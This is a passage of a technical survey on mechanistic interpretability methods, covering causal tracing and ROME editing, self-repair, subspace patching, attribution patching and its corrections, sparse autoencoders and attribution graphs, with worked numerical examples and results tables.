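In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to investigate where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising with three runs. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually prevents the model from answering correctly. The third keeps the noise but restores an internal state to its value from the first run.

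Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. They then built ROME, an editing method that inserts a new fact by making a small change to the weights of one such layer. On a standard test set, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

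In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no link between tracing results and editing success, although the editing result had seemed to confirm the tracing result. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where the trace is strongest. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

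ROME's average editing score was also above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so success at a traced layer was not strong evidence that the layer stored the fact. They also designed an editing task that mimics causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the goal. Tracing results correlated with editing success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing could still be right about where information passes in a normal run, because an edit can change the output by adding a new answer to the residual stream at a place the old answer never came from.

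*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported, and absent for many individual facts. The method is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

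### When other parts take over

Patching can mislead even when the computation is exact. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found eight backup heads that then did more of the copying. Someone who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers barely matter, although they do much of the copying in a normal run.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled that out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total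 effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let everything downstream respond.

If later layers build on what a layer wrote, the total effect of replacing its output should be at least as large as its direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Such changes in later layers were strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from reduced suppression rather than from a backup taking over. Late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the answer had less support.

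Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varies too much to correct every patching score by a fixed factor. For the same head, it can be near zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another.

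Some self-repair happens without any learned backup. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, so the last normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this effect. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank about 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its value from another text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros.

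Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, meaning that the two vectors tended to point in opposing directions. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Patching one layer in such a model therefore also changes how much the next layer cancels, and the measured effect combines both changes. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so patching results from GPT-2 small may look cleaner than they would in most newer models.

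McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact model is responsible for the output, or the layers that compensate after its removal. A component may have a large direct effect, measured in the intact model, but a small total effect, measured by removing the component. Such a component is a good candidate for a second experiment that removes it together with its likely backups.

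### States the model never reaches

The choice of replacement value can make the results less reliable. Later layers may rely on a head's average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set outputs to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really have.

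Patching in a value from another prompt may create a new combination of activations, even though the model has produced each value separately. For example, after a patch on the Mary prompt, one head can carry the signal for a repeated "Mary" while the rest of the residual stream carries the signal for a repeated "John", and no sentence of this form produces both. Patching several parts together reduces such conflicts but gives a less specific answer.

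### Patching a single direction

The problem gets worse when researchers patch only part of an activation. A layer's output carries many kinds of information, so researchers may look for the one direction that carries a particular kind, such as the position of the repeated name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until copying only the activation's value along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows how this search can succeed with a direction the model doesn't use.

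Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. When we patch the third value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. But patching along the diagonal between the first two values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first value differs between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second value, which is normally zero.

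The same thing happened in GPT-2 small, with the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send. Patching along a direction that DAS found among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching all the neurons in that layer increased the difference by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations can't affect anything downstream. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

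These dormant paths may also explain the editing puzzle. The paper shows that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style change in the weights, so an edit could work by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their most technical objection is that the check also rejects the correct direction. In the toy network, dropping the ineffective part of the third direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, even though that direction accounts for the whole effect. The MLP direction also flipped the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, against about 70% for a residual stream direction in their own replication, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on facts,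 Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could simply learn to produce one answer.

The toy calculation does show that the check alone isn't conclusive. But the comparison between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole layer doesn't depend on that check. The low flip rate is also weaker counterevidence than it seems, because several components share the position signal and one of them could matter without changing the final choice. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the facts experiment is stronger, because directions trained and tested on the same pair provide little evidence about how a model recalls facts in general.

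Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect has the opposite sign. In the toy network, the third value contributes +4, the diagonal direction +4, and the direction perpendicular to both −4, for a total of 4. In an ordinary run, the last two contributions always cancel.

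Whether DAS picks such a direction depends largely on its training objective, which usually rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer. On a sentiment task in six small models, directions trained this way in the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, and its effect stayed close to that target across fourteen models. This suggests testing any learned direction by patching the whole state at the same place, which takes little compute. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the extra effect is not evidence that the direction isolates the concept better.

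### The cost, and a shortcut

Patching needs a separate run for every component at every position. For the heads of GPT-2 small on a 14-token prompt, that is 2,016 runs, which is easy. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take about a month for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable result needs many pairs.

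Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient:

estimated effect = (a_ref − a_orig) · ∂F/∂a

Here F is the target, a_orig and a_ref are the component's activations in the original and reference runs, and the gradient comes from the original run. Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, which change by 0.5 and −0.2 from the original run to the reference run, and the gradients are −2 and 1. The estimate is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.2) × 1 = −1.2, so putting the reference value into the original run should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. Gradient times input works the same way but uses the change from the input to zero instead of the change between two runs.

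Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, which is enough to score all 2.7 billion neuron positions. Scores that use the gradient from the original run estimate the effect of noising. To estimate the effect of denoising, a researcher uses the gradient from the reference run and reverses the subtraction.

The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the patch, but often it doesn't. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank the components, then patch them exactly, starting with the largest estimates. Each exact patch takes one more run. This catches components with inflated estimates, but it can miss an important component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

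The shortcut also works for the connections between components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* automated the backward search that Wang and colleagues did by hand, starting at the output and patching each incoming connection to see whether it mattered. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead scored all the connections with the gradient formula and kept the highest-scoring ones. On two of three tasks where researchers had already mapped a circuit, including the Mary task and its variants, this recovered the known circuit better than the slower search did. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods, pruning with the gradient first and then running the exact search on what remained.

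## When does the gradient shortcut give the wrong answer?

Attribution patching goes wrong when the slope at one end of a change is a poor guide to the rest of it, which often happens in attention heads. If two tokens compete for a head's attention, the weight on one of them is

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is its match score minus the other token's. Suppose z is 6 in the original run and −2 in the reference run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.020. The head has moved most of its attention to another token, yet a ranking by these estimates would put its query and key near the bottom.

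The gradient at −2 is much more accurate because the curve is steeper there. It predicts 0.840 for the change back to 6, within 5% of the true value. But researchers can't simply use the reference run's gradient instead, because it estimates the effect of denoising, which can differ from the effect of noising.

Adding the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, barely improves the estimate from 6 and ruins the one from −2:

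| Estimate | From 6 to −2 | From −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.878 | 0.878 |
| Slope only | −0.020 | 0.840 |
| Slope and second derivative, one step | −0.098 | 3.399 |
| Slope and second derivative, five steps | −0.920 | 0.907 |

The curve stays nearly flat for some distance below 6, so the drop barely affects either derivative at 6. At −2 the slope is increasing, and the correction extrapolates that increase. Taking five equal steps and measuring both derivatives again at the start of each gives a roughly correct answer in both directions.

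### AtP* and the components that go missing

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied why attribution patching misses components that exact patching identifies as important. Using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, they traced the misses to saturation and cancellation. On a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, many of the worst misses were queries and keys that changed an attention weight a lot, as in the sigmoid example.

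Their improved method, AtP*, computes that part exactly. It combines the reference query with the original keys, runs the softmax again, and uses the gradient only for the steps after the attention weights. In the example, it would start from the true change of −0.878. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

Cancellation is a problem even when the gradient is fairly accurate. Suppose a component directly adds 1.00 to a logit, and later layers respond by lowering the logit by 0.90. The true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 10%, it gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

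AtP* deals with this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking the layer that opposes the component raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00. AtP* then averages the absolute values, so the component no longer looks negligible. The average is useful for ranking components, but it no longer estimates the patching effect. The method helps less over many prompt pairs because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on the next.

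Both fixes can still miss effects, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the components with the largest estimates, 1,024 in their example, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is not true of redundant components.

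### Poor estimates can still find a circuit

Syed and colleagues compared their gradient scores for connections with exact patching on the Python documentation task. The two agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and the exact effects were on average about half as large as the scores. For the most overestimated connections, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to its reference value. The effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the starting slope overestimated the full effect. For the saturated attention weight, the starting slope instead underestimated it.

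The same kind of scores recovered known circuits well, because finding a circuit only requires separating the connections that matter from the many that don't. Suppose 97 of 100 connections have no effect and an estimate of zero. The other three have true effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but estimates of 0.3, 3 and 0.3. R-squared is 0.27 here too, mostly because of the one large overestimate. Keeping the three highest estimates still recovers the circuit perfectly, but ranking connections by their estimates puts the wrong one first.

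The shortcut can also fail completely because of the choice of target. Some researchers measure patching effects by the KL divergence between the patched output and the model's normal output. Before any patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every component scores zero. Syed and colleagues used targets such as the logit difference instead.

### Measuring the curvature

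Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target with respect to that activation. The first term extends the second-derivative correction in the sigmoid example to vectors. A program can compute Hδ without building the table, by multiplying the gradient by δ and differentiating the result in another backward pass. The whole calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. Under mild smoothness assumptions, the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the size of δ, so the correction works best for small changes.

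The same term gives a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A score near zero means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. In the sigmoid example, the score is about 4 from one end and 3 from the other, although one estimate is almost entirely wrong and the other is within 5%. A high score is therefore a reason to check an estimate, not a measure of its error. Zhang and Wang found the same on 3,600 scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

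A correction can partly fix attribution patching's underestimate of a head's effect. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small belongs to the known circuit for the Mary task and has an effect of 0.765 by exact patching, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so it just misses a list of the top 26 heads, the size of the full circuit. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

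### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature comes mostly from the network after the patched component. A change in a neuron's input passes through the neuron's own activation function and then through the attention, normalization and MLP layers that follow. In three models, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's own. The correlation between the two was only 0.04. When Zhang and Wang corrected their estimates using the activation function's curvature alone, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

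The argument is convincing for attention heads, because the patch is applied to the head's output, after the softmax, so any curvature must come later. For neurons, the paper's own results suggest otherwise. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output with the corresponding value, and the rest of the network is the same in both cases. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% for neuron inputs and only 6.2% for neuron outputs. Most of the error for inputs therefore seems to come from the neuron's activation function.

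The failure of the local correction is also weak evidence, because their formula for it omits the gradient that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the target. In practice, researchers can avoid much of the problem by scoring neuron outputs, as Kramár and colleagues did for this reason.

### Which tasks the correction helps

When a single correction overshoots, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps, as in the last row of the sigmoid table. The limit on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps, while the cost rises in proportion to it. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

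| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-type prompts | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary-type prompts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, Mary-type prompts | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 small, choosing a later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
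| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

A single correction makes the estimate worse in one case, Pythia-410M on Mary-type prompts. The patches there are so large that the correction overshoots, as it did from −2 in the sigmoid example. With five steps, the estimate is only slightly better than the gradient alone.

On factual prompts, the error stays between 32% and 64% in every model tested, even with five-step correction. This is surprising because both this correction and Integrated Gradients should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. On the Mary-type prompts in Pythia-410M, increasing the points for Integrated Gradients from 10 to 35 left the error at about 18%. Something besides curvature may contribute to the error, such as a mismatch between the intervention the methods estimate and the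 one used for the exact measurements.

Integrated Gradients needs a lot of compute here because it requires a separate path for each head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points for each means 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. Patching every head exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so for units as large as heads, the exact answer can take less compute than a refined estimate.

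### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

estimated effect = (a_ref − a_orig) · ρ

Relevance patching (RelP) computes the coefficient ρ using rules that hold normalization scales and attention weights constant, split relevance equally between the factors of a product, and use the ratio of output to input for smooth activation functions. It takes no more passes than attribution patching.

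On 100 pairs of Mary-type prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for the gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also gave clear gains for the residual stream and smaller ones for attention outputs. A few very wrong values can destroy a correlation, so some of the gradient estimates may still have been useful. In GPT-2 small, for instance, attribution patching is known to do badly on the first MLP layer, which acts almost as an extension of the embedding.

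RelP has no counterpart to the error formula above, so nothing guarantees that its estimates are close to the true effect. For example, when the input to a neuron with GPT-2's GELU activation function moves from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.00. The gradient predicts a change of −0.34, which has the wrong sign, and RelP's ratio predicts +0.09, which has the right sign but is far too small. RelP also holds attention weights constant, so its estimates omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend.

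### When two tokens carry the same information

Sometimes the gradient agrees with exact patching, but both seem to miss an effect that appears only when two inputs are removed together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the match score for either of the first two positions, the softmax moves that weight to the other one and the output is still 1. Removing both scores changes the output to 0.

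The gradient for a match score a_j shows why it can't detect this:

∂F/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_k is the attention weight on position k and g_k is the gradient of the target F with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, the differences are zero and so is the gradient with respect to the scores. Zero is the correct answer for a patch to one score, and is misleading only if the aim is to find everything the output depends on.

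Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, tries to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. During the backward pass, it flattens the attention weights by computing the softmax at a higher temperature, usually 2. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, which gives the third position, whose value differs from the other two, more influence on the gradient. GIM also holds normalization scales constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

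The halving corrects a double count. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full product once through the query and once through the key. But if a component affects only the query, the gradient's prediction is already correct, and halving it makes it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that changes to a model's activations won't always affect all the interacting scores.

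They found this kind of self-repair in every input they examined. On MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much performance the selected connections preserve. Syed and colleagues' method scored 0.93, and a version of it that uses Integrated Gradients scored 1.56. On the benchmark's other measure, which uses the absolute values of the scores, GIM did about as well as the Integrated Gradients version.

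GIM can find better circuits than exact patching of one connection at a time. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5 0.5B, GIM scored 2.47 and exact patching scored 0.85. Exact patching was slightly ahead on Mary-type prompts with GPT-2 small, 2.30 to 2.24. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On Mary-type prompts in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. These results are compatible, because GIM is designed to estimate joint effects and should be expected to disagree with single patches.

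### Learning from a few exact measurements

When researchers run exact patches to check estimates, they also learn how far off those estimates were. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to correct the estimates for components that haven't been patched. Its method, Guided-AP, runs 256 exact patches for each MLP layer, which has 14,336 neurons in Gemma 2 9B. It uses 64 on a random sample that covers the whole range of estimates, and adds the sample's median error to every estimate it doesn't check. It uses the other 192 on the largest estimates.

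This works because errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases in Gemma 2 9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors shared a sign. But the sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on Mary-type prompts nearly doubled.

They also timed the alternatives on one layer of Gemma 2 9B at a time. For 30 groups of Mary-type prompts, with the error given as a share of the total size of all true effects, they found:

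| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, then exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then exact patches | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One curvature correction for each of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction for each of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

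The five-step correction for 256 neurons took longer than patching the whole layer exactly. In another test, one Hessian calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the Hessian calculations ran one at a time. Zhang and Wang's earlier paper describes a way to reduce the computation by calculating a single product, Hδ, for all components together. But each component's share of that product also includes its interactions with the others. When all 1,152 heads of Qwen3 8B were included, the typical head's combined interactions were 77 times as large as its own curvature.

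Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on the three tasks in Gemma 2 9B, compared with spending the same time on additional exact patches. However, the uncorrected estimates were already accurate, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction also adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, which leaves their order unchanged. It is therefore more useful for estimating the size of effects than for finding important neurons.

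Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 groups of calibration prompts to measure the average error for individual heads. They then used these averages to correct the same heads' estimated average effects on new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On Mary-type prompts in Qwen2.5 7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large. Where the correction helped, they project that it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration used.

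### A procedure for using the shortcut

If exact patching is affordable, there is no need for an estimate. For larger searches, these results support a procedure with four steps:

1. **Screen.** Run attribution patching on every component, using a target such as the logit difference whose gradient isn't zero at the start. Score neurons by their outputs, and recompute the softmax for queries and keys.
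2. **Flag.** Compute the reliability score where the cost allows, and mark components above a threshold. On Mary-type prompts in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang got 97% of the benefit of correcting every head at 28% of the cost with a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% to 19% of components in three other models, but correcting those reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%. Components just below the cutoff for a circuit also deserve a check.
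3. **Correct.** Patch the flagged components exactly if there are few enough. Otherwise, use a curvature correction with several steps, because a single step can make the estimate worse. If the sizes of the remaining effects matter, patch a random sample of about 64 components and use their median error to adjust the others.
4. **Verify.** Patch every component that the conclusion depends on, starting with the largest estimates. Then patch random subsets of the rest to limit how large a missed effect could be. If a component may have backups, patch it together with them as well.

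## Should credit go to neurons or to learned features?

Attribution patching can rank every neuron in a model, but the ranking explains little unless someone can say what the top neurons do. For years most researchers thought this was usually hopeless, because a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the standard example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) still describes widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting language models neuron by neuron.

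Early results for language models were discouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata (October 2026), describes two from 2023. Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

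### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, two numbers can hold three concepts if the concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the dot product is 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the others, and a function such as max(0, x) sets the negative values to 0. When the first two are present together, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1, so this works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first number alone changes when any of the three concepts is present.

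Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction using a glossary by Nanda. If a network stores two concepts in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have its own neuron. A rotation separates these two concepts exactly. No rotation can do that for three concepts in two dimensions, so under superposition researchers have to learn the directions some other way.

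### What learned features are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns such directions from the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations a and then tries to rebuild x from them:

a = max(0, W_enc x + b) and x̂ = W_dec a

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token. There are usually many more features than entries in x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and researchers label the feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

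An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. To connect a feature before an MLP layer with a feature after it, a researcher has to go through the neurons. A transcoder avoids this by reading the MLP layer's input and predicting its output, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

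Explanations are shorter when each feature can write to many layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, give a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1.

### Building a graph for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to graph how a model reaches a particular next token. They call these attribution graphs, though "feature graphs" is a clearer name. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5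 Haiku completes with "Austin".

Replacing all the model's MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make two changes for the prompt they want to explain. They hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error node at each layer and token, which contains whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct there. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

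The edges come next. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the gradient of the target's input with respect to it. This is gradient times input again, but without the curvature that makes attribution patching unreliable. With attention and normalization held constant and the MLP layers replaced, everything between two features is linear, so the gradient is the same all along the way. The edges into a feature therefore add up exactly to its input.

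Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is 2.0. If a "state" feature adds 0.8 and an error node subtracts 0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 2.5. The "Texas" feature's activation is 2.5 if that exceeds its threshold and zero otherwise.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning step removes the nodes with little influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Dallas" gets 2.0 / 3.1, or about 0.65 of the influence on "Texas". If "Texas" has half the influence on "Austin", "Dallas" has 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.32 by that route. A direct edge worth 0.10 would bring its total to 0.42. For all routes at once, with the scaled edges in a matrix A, the total is

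B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. On one prompt, for instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but for that prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams in both papers depend partly on human judgement.

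### From Dallas to Austin

In the real graph, the "Dallas" features activate a group of Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote capital cities in general. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the "Austin" logit directly. A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to the "Austin" features, so the model doesn't rely only on identifying the state first.

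A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, and the team tested it on that model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento". When they inserted Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta". These answers are hard to explain unless the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

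Other interventions fit the graphs less neatly. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some of which estimate the sum while another computes its last digit. When the team pushed the features for the final 6 of "36" to the opposite of their normal value, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 of "59" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The digit path clearly matters, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answer when its features are suppressed.

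### How closely the replacement matches the model

| Measure | Result reported by Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next token as the original | 50% of test prompts (18-layer model) |
| Average error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Active features per token | 88 (18-layer model), 235 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model | 0.72 |
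| Similarity between the two models' responses to the same change, one layer later | About 0.8 (cosine similarity) |

The 50% comes from a fairly hard test. It used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, because very predictable tokens would have inflated the result. It also measured the replacement model without the error nodes that the graphs include.

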